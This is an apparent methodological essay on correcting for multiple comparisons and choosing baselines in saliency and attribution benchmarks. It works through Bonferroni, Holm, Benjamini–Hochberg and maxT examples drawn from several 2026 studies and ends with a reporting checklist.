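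On Max-Sensitivity, the mark is closer to evidence that two versions of the study's own method perform equally. They scored 0.166 and 0.170, and the same calculation gives an interval of about −0.003 to 0.011 for the difference. Even the upper end is small compared with the scores of the other methods in the table, which were between 0.30 and 1.29.

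## Correcting for the number of comparisons

The more tests a benchmark runs, the more significant results it will produce by luck. Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 methods with a random map, using 13 metric variants on all eight of their datasets and one more, Impact Coverage, on the three datasets of large images. That makes

14 × (13 × 8 + 3) = 1,498 tests.

Each test used a significance threshold of 0.01, and the preprint mentions no correction for the number of tests. If every method were no better than the random baseline, about 15 tests would still be significant on average.

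Those 15 do not change the main pattern. The two greyscale datasets alone had 364 tests, and most methods beat the random map there on nearly all metrics. But the 15 matter to a reader who picks out a single result, such as a method's only success on ImageNet.

Correcting for 1,498 tests only modestly increases the share of images a method must win. In a one-sided sign test, which counts only wins and losses, a method passes at the 0.01 level if it wins on at least 148 of 256 images (58%). Dividing the threshold by 1,498 raises that minimum to 164 images (64%).

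### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Suppose a benchmark tests four methods against a random map and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.045, all below 0.05. The table shows the cut-off that each of three procedures applies to each p-value.

| Method | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| B | 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
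| C | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Significant | | A | A, B | A, B, C, D |

The **Bonferroni** correction accepts a result if its p-value is at most α/m, where α is the target error rate and m is the number of tests. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive, at or below α. Each useless method passes with probability at most α/m, and the probability that at least one passes is no more than the sum of these probabilities. Even if all m methods are useless, that sum is at most m × α/m = α.

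**Holm** controls the same error rate but relaxes the cut-off as it goes:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its cut-off. Everything before it is significant.

In the example, Holm stops at C, so D is not significant even though it would meet its own cut-off.

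Hemerik (2026) proves in *Multiple Testing* that the relaxation is safe. If N of the methods are useless, all N are still on the list until Holm accepts one of them, so the cut-off up to that point is at most α/N. By the Bonferroni argument, the probability that any of their p-values is that small is at most α. Under the same conditions, Holm accepts everything that Bonferroni accepts and sometimes more, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni for deciding which results are significant.

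**Benjamini–Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m.
3. Accept the results with the k smallest p-values, including any that missed their own cut-off.

The procedure estimates the share of false positives at each possible cut-off. If the cut-off is the k-th smallest p-value, p₍ₖ₎, useless methods produce at most m × p₍ₖ₎ false positives on average. There are k significant results in all, so the estimated share is m × p₍ₖ₎/k. The procedure selects the longest list of results for which this share is at most α.

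Software usually reports adjusted p-values, which the reader can compare directly with α. Bonferroni multiplies each p-value by m. Holm multiplies the k-th smallest by m − k + 1, then raises it to the previous adjusted value if it is lower. For Benjamini–Hochberg, *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, gives the formula

q₍ₖ₎ = the smallest value of (m/j) × p₍ⱼ₎ over all j ≥ k, capped at 1.

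#### Dependence between the tests

Bonferroni and Holm are valid however the tests depend on each other, because the probability of at least one false positive never exceeds the sum of the individual tests' false-positive probabilities. Dependence only affects how much power is lost unnecessarily. If all the methods are compared against the same random maps, their false positives tend to occur together, so the probability of at least one is well below α.

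Benjamini–Hochberg is valid for independent tests and for a form of positive dependence, which roughly means that a small p-value in one test makes small p-values in the others more likely. For arbitrary dependence, a stricter version divides each cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. That sum is 2.3 for five tests and 7.9 for 1,498. The ordinary version is usually safe in practice. Hemerik notes that it is hard to find a dependence structure that makes Simes' test invalid, and that test uses the same cut-offs to test whether all the null hypotheses are true.

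Authors sometimes get these conditions wrong. *HistoAtlas* (2026), an atlas of tumour images, corrects two overlapping measures of patient survival separately, on the grounds that joint correction assumes independence. But overlapping measures tend to be positively dependent, which Benjamini–Hochberg allows.

### Corrections that use the correlation

A resampling correction can recover some of the power that Bonferroni and Holm lose when tests are positively correlated. The best-known is the maxT method. For a benchmark with one random map per image, it works as follows:

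1. Calculate each method's improvement over the random map on every image, and a test statistic for each method.
2. For each image, toss a coin. If it comes up heads, reverse the signs of all the methods' improvements on that image.
3. Recalculate the statistics and record the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. A method's adjusted p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest statistic is at least as large as the method's real one.

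Reversing all the methods together preserves the correlation between them. If two methods give nearly identical maps, their scores rise and fall together in every repetition, so they count as little more than one test. A sequential version, similar to Holm's method, removes the methods already found significant and repeats the procedure for the rest.

The advantage of maxT over Bonferroni depends on how correlated the comparisons are. In the earlier example with one shared random map per image, the correlation was 0.5. With 14 such methods and a family-wise error rate of 0.05, Bonferroni requires a one-sided p-value of at most 0.0036 for each method, whereas maxT would require about 0.0055. With ten random maps per image, the correlation was only 0.09, so maxT would improve little on Bonferroni.

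### The Friedman test and Nemenyi comparisons

A benchmark that ranks methods across several networks often uses the Friedman test. For each network, the experimenter ranks the k methods from 1 (best) to k, then averages each method's ranks over the N networks. If the methods were equally good, every average rank R_j would be close to (k + 1)/2. The test statistic measures how far they are from that value:

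χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × Σ (R_j − (k + 1)/2)².

Under the null hypothesis, the test statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of methods. A small p-value shows that some methods consistently rank higher than others, but not which ones.

The Nemenyi comparisons then look at all pairs. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference

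CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N)).

The value of q comes from the distribution of the gap between the largest and smallest of k random values. It therefore already accounts for the number of pairs, and comparisons within that metric need no further correction. For 11 methods at the 0.05 level, q is 3.22. With eight networks, CD is 3.22 × √(132/48), or 5.34, which is more than half the distance between first and last place.

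### The eight-backbone benchmark

Nishankar and colleagues used these tests in their August 2026 preprint. Their eight backbones are ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and six newer transformers or hybrids (Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT-S, MobileViT-v2 and two sizes of EfficientViT). Two of the 13 methods work only on ViT-B/16, so the tests cover the other 11. Every method explains the network's predicted class, and every map is normalised the same way.

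In the opening table, a random map scores 0.61 on the Pointing Game and 0.18 on the energy-based version. Six of the 90 Pointing Game scores are below 0.61. Three of these are from Grad-CAM++, on ViT-B/16 and both EfficientViTs, and two are from the gradient and Input×Gradient on MaxViT.

The sixth is Grad-CAM's 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50 and 1.00 on three other backbones. Its energy-based score on EfficientViT-B2 is 0.27, which is still above chance, so the map contains some information about the object's location even though its peak is often in the wrong place. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure to EfficientViT's linear attention, which lets every position draw on the whole image and leaves the last feature map flatter than Swin's. They measured this on only 20 images, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

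They ran one Friedman test per metric and applied Bonferroni to the five p-values. Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg give the last two columns.

| Metric | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Max-Sensitivity | 0.00006 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| Pointing Game | 0.00015 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
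| Faithfulness correlation | 0.57 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Sparseness measures how concentrated a map is. The faithfulness estimate removes pixels in batches of 448 and checks whether the drops in output match the attributions.

Whether the faithfulness estimate is significant depends on the correction procedure. Bonferroni multiplies its p-value of 0.011 by five, which gives 0.055, and Nishankar and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Holm multiplies it by only two, because three smaller p-values are already significant. The adjusted p-value is then 0.022, which is significant with the same error guarantee as Bonferroni.

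They reported Nemenyi comparisons only for metrics that passed the corrected Friedman test, so there are none for the faithfulness estimate. On that metric, the average ranks from their published scores are 3.1 for the gradient, 3.4 for RISE and 8.8 for LIME. Both gaps to LIME exceed the critical difference of 5.34, though RISE's only narrowly. Using Holm would have supported two more findings from the same data, that the gradient and RISE each differ from LIME. It would still not have shown that any method beats chance on this metric, because there is no random score for it.

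#### Does Bonferroni need independent metrics?

The Bonferroni correction is valid whether or not the metrics are independent, as the proof above shows, although Nishankar and colleagues write that it assumes independence. They also write that their corrected p-values are conservative because the metrics are related, and they are probably right. If the five tests were independent and all the null hypotheses true, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, almost exactly the intended 5%. Positive dependence would lower it.

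#### Single images and averages again

They also claim that faithfulness correlation cannot rank methods. In their plot, every method's average score on each backbone lies inside a band of ±0.234, the typical standard deviation of scores for single images.

An average should be compared with its standard error, not with the band. With 1,000 images, the standard error is 0.234/√1000, or 0.0074. The highest average in the table, 0.085, would then be more than 11 standard errors above zero, even though it is well inside the band.

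However, some of the averages may come from far fewer images. Every Pointing Game score for PVT-v2, MobileViT and EfficientViT-B1 is a multiple of 0.02. With 1,000 images, about half of the 33 scores should end in an odd digit, so these columns probably come from 50 images each. If the faithfulness correlations for these backbones also average 50 images, their standard error is 0.033. The root mean square of the 33 averages is 0.035, about what noise alone would produce, so the metric may be as uninformative on these three backbones as claimed. On ViT-B/16, the root mean square is 0.017, more than twice what noise would produce if that column averages 1,000 images.

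The Friedman p-value of 0.57 means only that the methods showed no consistent order across backbones. They could be equally good, rank differently on each backbone, or differ by too little to detect with eight backbones.

### The limit set by eight backbones

With eight backbones, a two-sided Wilcoxon test cannot give a p-value below 2/2⁸, or 0.0078, even if a method beats the baseline on all of them. Since 0.05/0.0078 is 6.4, no result can be significant at the 0.05 level after Bonferroni correction for more than six tests. Testing 11 methods against the random map would give adjusted p-values of at least 0.086. A ninth backbone would lower that minimum to 0.043.

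Holm has the same limit if every test uses eight backbones, because the smallest p-value fails at the first step. It can help when other tests in the family have more data. In *EnvOS* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, six smaller p-values pass first, and two contrasts with eight wins and no losses get an adjusted p-value of 0.047.

Nishankar and colleagues did not test the methods against chance, but their published Pointing Game scores make such a test possible. The table treats 0.61 as the exact chance score and each backbone as one observation. The maxT column comes from the sequential version of the procedure, with signs reversed by backbone instead of by image.

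| Method | Backbones above chance | Wilcoxon p | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | maxT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, GradientSHAP, occlusion, RISE, LIME | 8 of 8 | 0.008 | 0.086 | 0.012 | 0.031 |
| Grad-CAM | 7 of 8 | 0.016 | 0.086 | 0.021 | 0.039 |
| Gradient | 7 of 8 | 0.039 | 0.12 | 0.048 | 0.10 |
| Input×Gradient | 7 of 8 | 0.047 | 0.12 | 0.052 | 0.10 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 5 of 8 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

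No method is significant under Holm's correction, but eight methods beat chance under maxT at the same family-wise error rate. There are 256 ways to reverse the signs, and at least one method wins or loses on every backbone in only eight of them, which gives a p-value of 8/256, or 0.031. The seven methods that won on all eight backbones share most of their pattern of wins, so they add much less to the family-wise error rate than Holm's correction allows for.

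These p-values are somewhat too small, because two of the backbones are versions of EfficientViT, so their results are not fully independent. The p-values also measure only how consistent a method's advantage is, not how large it is. For example, Integrated Gradients beat chance on MaxViT by only 0.01.

#### Average ranks can mislead

The random map can also be ranked with the 11 methods as a twelfth competitor. After a Bonferroni correction for the 11 comparisons with the random map, a method passes if its average rank is at least 5.1 better than the random map's, which is 11.3. Grad-CAM++ passes with an average rank of 5.8, even though it lost to the random map on three backbones. Integrated Gradients fails with an average rank of 7.6, even though it did not lose to the random map on any backbone.

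The gap in rank between a method and the random map depends on how many other methods score between them. When Grad-CAM++ does well, it beats most of the other methods, which widens the gap. Average ranks are useful for comparing the methods as a group, but paired differences are better for testing whether one method beats chance.

### What belongs in the family

The family should contain every test that could have supported the claim. If a paper claims only that one named method beats the random map on one metric chosen in advance, the family contains one test. If the authors searched a table of 14 methods and 13 metrics to find the result they report, the family contains every test in the table.

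Correcting each metric separately still leaves some false positives across a large benchmark. If every method were useless, a family-wise error rate of 0.05 for each of Gevaert and colleagues' 107 combinations of metric and dataset would allow about five combinations to contain a false positive.

Adding comparisons with tiny p-values to a family can lower the other adjusted p-values under Benjamini–Hochberg, but not under Holm. Suppose an ImageNet comparison has a p-value of 0.02 in a family of 14 where the other 13 p-values are large. Both procedures adjust it to 0.28. Now add 182 comparisons on MNIST, all with tiny p-values. Holm still gives 0.28, because it multiplies 0.02 by the number of tests left after the 182 smaller p-values, which is 14. Benjamini–Hochberg multiplies by all 196 tests and divides by the p-value's rank, which gives 196 × 0.02/183, or 0.021. The expected share of false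 positives among all the significant results is still low, but the few that occur may be the ImageNet results that readers care about. Easy and hard datasets should therefore be separate families under Benjamini–Hochberg.

Holm gains less power over Bonferroni when the family includes tests that nobody expects to succeed. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), a paper on product experiments, found a gain of only about half a percentage point when the family included "guardrail" metrics, which had no bearing on whether to launch, and about 4.5 points without them. Researchers running a saliency benchmark could leave a metric out of the family if they include it only as a check, decide to leave it out before they see the results, and do not claim a success on it later.

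#### One study under three families

In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) asked whether the attention weights of neural networks trained on gene activity in single cells reveal which genes regulate each other. Trivial baselines such as a gene's variance predicted the effects of switching genes off better than attention did, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.88 against 0.70. He recomputed his conclusions under three families of comparisons.

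The main family has 95 tests, of which 63 remained significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. One alternative family includes all 153 entries in the study's list of analyses, and another keeps one test from each analysis, 27 in total. Of 17 headline inferences, 12 were stable across all three families. Reporting this stability is more informative than defending one family, because nearly a third of the inferences depend on the choice.

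One weakness of the check is that 58 of the 153 entries are descriptive or bootstrap results without a p-value, so it is unclear what correcting them means. By contrast, in one of its analyses, *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* corrected only for the 324 of 360 planned comparisons that gave a p-value.

Kendiukhov also says that all his primary conclusions "remain significant" under every family of tests, but some of them are null results. One is that attention and simple correlation predict equally well. The p-value for that comparison is 0.73, which was never significant, and a stricter correction can only raise it. There is better evidence for another null result, that attention adds nothing to simple gene statistics. The confidence interval for the change in AUC is −0.001 to 0.000, which rules out any useful gain whichever family is used.

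The published adjusted p-values cannot all come from one family of 95 tests either. In the table, a raw p-value of 0.002 becomes 0.011 while one of 0.005 becomes 0.007, but Benjamini–Hochberg never reverses the order of two p-values in the same family. If exactly 63 of 95 tests are significant at 0.05 after correction, every test with a raw p-value up to 64 × 0.05/95, or 0.034, must be among them. Yet the table marks raw values of 0.030, 0.031 and 0.032 as not significant. Kendiukhov lists one of these results, for his own method of improving the analysis on real data, among the key null findings. The main conclusion about trivial baselines is unaffected, because its p-values are below 10⁻¹² and would remain significant in any of these families.

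#### Tests that nobody reported

Correcting the published results for multiple comparisons is useless if the authors chose them because they were significant. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applied Benjamini–Hochberg to its 30 headline rejections, and all 30 passed. When every p-value on a list of 30 is at most 0.05, the largest meets its cut-off of 30 × 0.05/30 = 0.05, so the procedure keeps the whole list. The study calls this check "a weak sieve" and relies instead on corrections within each analysis.

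In saliency benchmarks, the unreported tests often come from settings that were tried and discarded. Three fill-ins, two removal orders and three layers give 18 versions of a comparison. If the versions were independent, a useless method would have a 60% chance of passing at least one at the 0.05 level. They are correlated, so the chance is lower but still well above 5%. Researchers can count all 18 versions as tests in the correction or choose the settings on separate images.

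Deciding to collect more data can also add to the number of tests. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a study of combining answers from language models, added a second benchmark based on the result of the first. It later corrected for this by testing the pooled results at a significance threshold of 0.025 instead of 0.05, and the same two results remained significant.

When the right family is debatable, authors can report corrections for more than one. *EnvOS* corrects each block of its experiments separately and then the whole paper together, and labels any result that passes only the narrower correction.

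### Does correction hide real effects?

Correction can make tests miss real effects, sometimes many of them. If a method is better than a random map with a Cohen's d of 0.2, a two-sided test at 0.01 on 256 images has a 73% chance of detecting the difference. With Bonferroni correction for 1,498 tests, the chance drops to 10%.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) cites this loss of power to argue against a single correction across all its tests. It applies the Holm correction within each group of tests and adds that its main hypotheses are logically independent. Independence is a poor reason, because at least one false positive is more likely when tests are independent than when they are positively dependent. A better reason for separate families is that the hypotheses address separate questions, and the authors would have reported each answer regardless of the others.

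A benchmark on images can recover the lost power more easily by using more images. In the example, about 660 images would restore the 73% chance even with the full Bonferroni correction. That is 2.6 times as many images for 1,498 times as many tests. Metrics such as deletion need no labels for the additional images. Trained networks are harder to add, so a benchmark with few of them benefits most from a small family fixed in advance or from maxT.

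The choice of correction also depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Someone screening 14 methods for a closer look can tolerate a few false positives, so Benjamini–Hochberg is a sensible choice. A paper that recommends one method because it beats chance needs to control the family-wise error rate. Hemerik notes that researchers tend to publish rejected null hypotheses, while they make no claim when a result is non-significant.

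Authors can also report the size of every difference, significant or not. For 14 methods, Bonferroni intervals use a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/14, or 99.6%, and are about 49% wider than ordinary 95% intervals. The probability that all 14 intervals contain their true differences is then at least 95%.

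## Audits that used a baseline and a correction, and what to report

Three 2026 studies of language models used both a baseline and a correction for multiple tests. Their lessons also apply to saliency maps.

- Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, audited methods that try to name the step at which an AI agent's task went wrong.
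- Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP and similar methods find the internal features that affect a language model's output.
- Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, introduced a method that ranks a language model's internal components and compared it with a random order and many other methods.

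Of the image benchmarks discussed earlier, the 2024 journal version of Gevaert and colleagues' benchmark uses both a random baseline and a correction for multiple comparisons. Nishankar and colleagues and Trędowicz and colleagues did not test their methods against a random map.

### Results that changed with the baseline

An AI agent completes a task in steps, for example by calling an airline's booking software several times. Each failed run in Naagarajan and Streif's audit has a label for the step where it went wrong, and a method scores a hit if it names that step. The baseline is the best of three rules: always name the first step, always name the middle step, or always name the last step. The audit uses this instead of a uniform guess, which is right with probability 1/n in a run of n steps. To avoid favouring the baseline, Naagarajan and Streif chose the rule on a random half of the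 runs, scored it on the other half, and averaged the scores over 2,000 splits.

| Test set | Uniform guess | Best positional rule | Best method in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail tasks, Llama-3.1-8B agent | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Airline tasks, Llama-3.1-70B agent | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Who&When (failed runs by groups of agents), algorithm-generated | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| ProcessBench (maths solutions with an error), GSM8K problems | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

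On the airline tasks, a score of 0.31 is more than twice the score from guessing uniformly but less than half the score from always naming the last step. If a paper reported only the uniform baseline, 0.31 would look like a success.

The positional rule is harder to beat than a uniform guess because the labels cluster at certain positions. It is a fair baseline because it is harder to beat only where they cluster. If every step were equally likely to have the label, any fixed position would be right with probability 1/n, the same as a uniform guess. The two baselines are nearly equal on the ProcessBench problems in the table. For photographs, a central blob is a baseline that tests for the same kind of clustering.

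A method that scores below the positional rule may still have found something. In most of the agents' failures, the agent gave up, and no single step had made the task impossible. In those cases, Naagarajan and Streif label the step where it gave up, usually the last one. When they explained this convention to a language model acting as a judge, its accuracy on the 8B agent's airline runs rose from 0.41 to 0.85, close to the 0.88 scored by always naming the last step. On 38 failures where replaying the run confirmed a decisive step, the best positional rule scored 0.442 and a uniform guess 0.425.

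Three rules may also be too few. On the algorithm-generated Who&When runs, always naming the second step scores 0.26. Including this baseline cuts the lead of the best method in the table, a GPT-4o judge, from 0.16 to 0.04. The best result from the paper that introduced Who&When is 0.254, just below the baseline. The strongest published system scores 0.516, well above it.

Naagarajan and Streif also tested ways of detecting whether a run had failed at all. They fixed three tests in advance and applied the Holm correction. One test compared their detector, which uses the agent's internal activations, with a baseline that uses the length of the transcript. The detector did clearly better, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.64. Counting the steps gave an AUC of 0.72, but none of the three tests used that baseline. Fixing the tests in advance prevents selective reporting, but it doesn't guarantee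 that the baseline is the strongest trivial one.

#### A tiny p-value that did not help

Xie and Al-Moubayed used GPT-2 Small and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into 32,768 features, most of them inactive in any one sentence. They trained two small classifiers, one linear and one nonlinear, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's importance to each classifier. To measure a feature's effect on GPT-2 itself, they switched the feature off or turned it up and recorded the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

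With the linear classifier, SHAP scores for a single sentence predicted these effects better than scores averaged over 2,000 sentences. The single-sentence scores had an average rank correlation of 0.41 with the size of the effects, against −0.27 for the averaged scores, and they did better on all 100 sentences tested (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁸).

That p-value would remain significant after correction for a billion tests, but the comparison was misleading because many features with high average scores are inactive in a given sentence, and switching off an inactive feature changes nothing. The single-sentence scores did better largely because they reflected which features were active. When Xie and Al-Moubayed compared only active features, the averaged scores did slightly better with the linear classifier (0.29 against 0.20, p = 0.07) and clearly better with the nonlinear one (0.37 against 0.08).

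Even among active features, the single-sentence scores still predicted the direction of the effects better than the averaged scores did. A random attribution has an expected correlation of zero. The single-sentence scores reached correlations of only 0.14 and 0.09 with the two classifiers, while the averaged scores had correlations of −0.31 and −0.44. Most of the difference comes from the averaged scores doing worse than random.

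#### Rivals that may be no better than random

Arora and colleagues used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which works much like insertion. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components of a language model, replaces the activations of the rest with activations from a different input, and measures how much of the original behaviour remains. The score is the area under the resulting curve.

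A random order scores about 0.25 by chance. It restores almost none of the behaviour when half the components are in place and all of it when every component is, so the second half of the curve contributes 0.5 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25 and the first half contributes almost nothing. On the validation data, Input×Gradient scored exactly 0.25 in four of the 12 combinations of task and model.

On the test data, the new method beat the random order by an average of 1.79, and beat one version of interchange intervention, which swaps components one at a time, by an average of 1.78. That version was therefore only 0.01 better than the random order, although it needed 63,000 to 144,000 passes through the model per task. The published tests all compare the new method with another method, so they do not establish which of the other methods beat the random order.

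### Results that changed with the correction

Naagarajan and Streif tested 30 pairs of a method and a test set against the positional baseline. In eight pairs, the bootstrap interval for the method's advantage was above zero. Six were significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, all from two language models that looked for the first wrong step in a maths solution.

The other two had p-values above 0.05 even before the correction. The bootstrap used for the intervals and the permutation test used for the p-values gave conflicting results in these borderline cases.

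Naagarajan and Streif separately tested a reimplementation of a published attribution system, which gives a clearer example of a result that was not significant after correction. It scored 0.254 on the algorithm-generated Who&When runs, 0.095 above the baseline of always naming the first step. Its p-value was 0.032, above their corrected cut-off of 0.025. That cut-off is consistent with a correction for two tests, and a correction across the whole audit would have been stricter.

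The published numbers are not enough to tell whether the GPT-4o judge did better than always naming the first step on the same runs. The judge was right on 38 of the 126 runs, and always naming the first step was right on 20. Naagarajan and Streif treat this as no clear advantage, but their tables give no interval or p-value for the difference. If the judge and the rule were never right on the same run, a sign test would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.025, and any overlap would lower it. With six smaller p-values in the family, Benjamini–Hochberg would count the difference as significant if its p-value were at most 7 × 0.05/30, or about 0.012. The p-value depends on how many runs both got right, which a reader can find only from the run-by-run results.

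#### Two significant results in 30 tests

Xie and Al-Moubayed first measured the effects of 20 randomly chosen features. Their tables contain more than 30 tests of whether attributions match the measured effects, with no correction for multiple comparisons, and two had p-values below 0.05. If no attribution were related to the effects, 30 tests would produce 1.5 such results on average. If the tests were also independent, the probability of two or more would be 45%.

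Some of these tests are duplicates, because SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of Input×Gradient give identical scores for a linear classifier. The published table omits the duplicates. Of the 22 remaining tests, one has a p-value below 0.05, at 0.048.

With only 20 features, each test would have about an 18% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.25 at the 0.05 level, so Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested all 116 features that passed their filter. The table shows the correlations with effect size for the nonlinear classifier. The raw p-values are calculated from the published correlations.

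| Method | Where the experimenters turned the feature up | Correlation | Raw p | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Last word only | 0.279 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Integrated Gradients | Last word only | 0.278 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Input×Gradient | Last word only | 0.197 | 0.034 | 0.080 |
| SHAP | Whole sentence | 0.210 | 0.024 | 0.126 |
| Input×Gradient | Whole sentence | 0.195 | 0.036 | 0.126 |

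The correction reversed the results in the last three rows. SHAP's result also depends on where the change is applied, since it is significant when the change is limited to the last word, the word whose features SHAP explained.

According to the study's abstract, most associations did not survive correction. In the last-word experiment on all 116 features, nine of the 15 tests were not significant after correction, but eight of those nine were not significant before it either.

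Xie and Al-Moubayed also drew 20 features ten times, and none of the 150 tests was significant after correction. This is weak evidence against the methods, because each test used only 20 features. For the linear classifier, SHAP's correlation with effect size averaged 0.26 over the ten draws. With all 116 features, a similar correlation of 0.24 was significant after correction.

#### Holm and Bonferroni on the same results

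Arora and colleagues compared their method with 18 alternatives, including the random order, on 12 combinations of task and model. Their method beat 17 of the alternatives in all 12 combinations, which gives each of those 17 comparisons the smallest possible two-sided Wilcoxon p-value, 2/2¹², or 0.0005. The Holm correction raises this to 0.009.

The remaining alternative, a version of the Node Pruning method, won two of the 12 comparisons, which gives a p-value of 0.027. Holm leaves that value unchanged because it is the largest of the 18. Bonferroni would have multiplied it by 18, to 0.49. The result against the random baseline is significant under either correction, but the claim to have significantly outperformed every competitor depends on using Holm.

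### Too few settings to test

Arora and colleagues could compare their method with another, UGS, in only three settings. Their method won all three by an average of 5.7, and they report no p-value in their table. With three pairs, an exact two-sided Wilcoxon test cannot give a p-value below 2/2³, or 0.25, however large the differences are.

The p-value may overstate the evidence even with 12 settings, because six of them use the same Llama model and the other six use three other models. Someone who wanted to generalise to new models could average the results for each model, but that would leave four observations, and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.125.

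The tests also cover only one metric, how much the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one, which Arora and colleagues trained their method to maximise. Their second metric, compactness, measures only how often the model prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small sets of components. On the validation data, their method averaged 0.48 on compactness and Integrated Gradients with ten steps averaged 0.47, so the large lead is specific to the first metric.

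### What a report should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attribution methods. Behind it are five choices that such methods often leave implicit: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input the method uses, which path it follows from there to the real input, how it alters inputs, and what quantity it passes back through the network. A reader needs these to know what an attribution means. To check a claim that one method beats another, or beats chance, the reader also needs the following:

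| Item | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Networks and checkpoints, explained output, layer, fill-in, smoothing, and how much tuning each method received | A better layer or more tuning looks like a better method |
| Baseline | How the random maps were made, how many per image, and which other trivial baselines were tried | A weak baseline makes a trivial pattern look like skill |
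| Unit of analysis | What counts as one observation, how many there are, and which share a model or a source | Thousands of images from one network appear to support a claim about all networks |
| Family | Every test that could have supported the claim, including discarded settings, and the correction used | A few lucky results look like findings |
| p-values | Exact raw and adjusted values for all tests | Nobody can tell whether the correction changed anything |
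| Effect sizes | The difference in the metric's own units, with an interval, and the chance score | A tiny difference looks important because it is significant |
| Per-item scores | A file with the score of every method and every random map on every image and network | Nobody can run a paired test or try another baseline |

The last item lets a reader check most of the others. Naagarajan and Streif wanted to apply their positional baseline to ten published Who&When results but had only the overall accuracies, not which runs each system got right, so they had to use a weaker, unpaired test. Six of the ten results beat the baseline. Naagarajan and Streif provide a script for benchmarks that publish the labelled steps. It calculates the positional baseline and scores any set of predictions against it.

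#### One claim, checked

Suppose a paper claims that its method beats nine others on four metrics. The method has the best average score on insertion, deletion, the energy-based Pointing Game and Max-Sensitivity.

How strongly a first place on all four metrics supports a method depends on how closely the metrics are related. If all ten methods were equally good, this one would come first on all four by luck in 1 of 10,000 benchmarks with independent metrics, but in 1 of 10 with metrics that always ranked the methods alike.

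Suppose the authors then supply the missing information:

- **Settings:** five named networks, with the same layer and fill-in for every method, and equal tuning on separate images
- **Baseline:** ten random maps per image, as coarse as the method's own maps
- **Unit of analysis:** an image, with its scores averaged over the five networks, for 1,000 observations
- **Family:** nine rivals on four metrics, plus the random maps on three, or 39 tests, with Holm's correction.

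The family leaves out the random maps on Max-Sensitivity, because noise is not a useful baseline there. The authors also publish the per-image scores, from which a reader can recalculate every test. In 36 of the 39, the method is ahead with a p-value below 0.0001. The other three are:

| Comparison | Average improvement | 95% interval | Raw p | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, against Grad-CAM | 0.006 | 0.001 to 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.036 |
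| Deletion, against SmoothGrad | 0.004 | 0.000 to 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| Deletion, against coarse random maps | 0.002 | −0.003 to 0.007 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The first result remains significant after correction, but the effect is small. If the method beats the coarse random maps by 0.150 on insertion, its lead over Grad-CAM is only 4% of that margin.

The correction reversed the second result, since the lead over SmoothGrad was significant before it. The third result is due to the baseline. On deletion, which was listed as a success in the original claim, the method convincingly beat eight rivals but could not be distinguished from coarse noise, so those eight may well be worse than noise.

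On Max-Sensitivity, the method is more stable than its rivals, but a blank map would be more stable still.

The authors also cannot extend the claim to networks in general. With each network as one observation and Holm's correction for 39 tests, they would need at least 11 networks, even if the method won on all of them.

The evidence supports this version of the claim: "On these five networks, our method beats nine others on insertion and the energy-based Pointing Game, though its lead over Grad-CAM on insertion is small. Its maps are also more stable than those of the other nine. On deletion, we found no clear advantage over random maps of the same coarseness."
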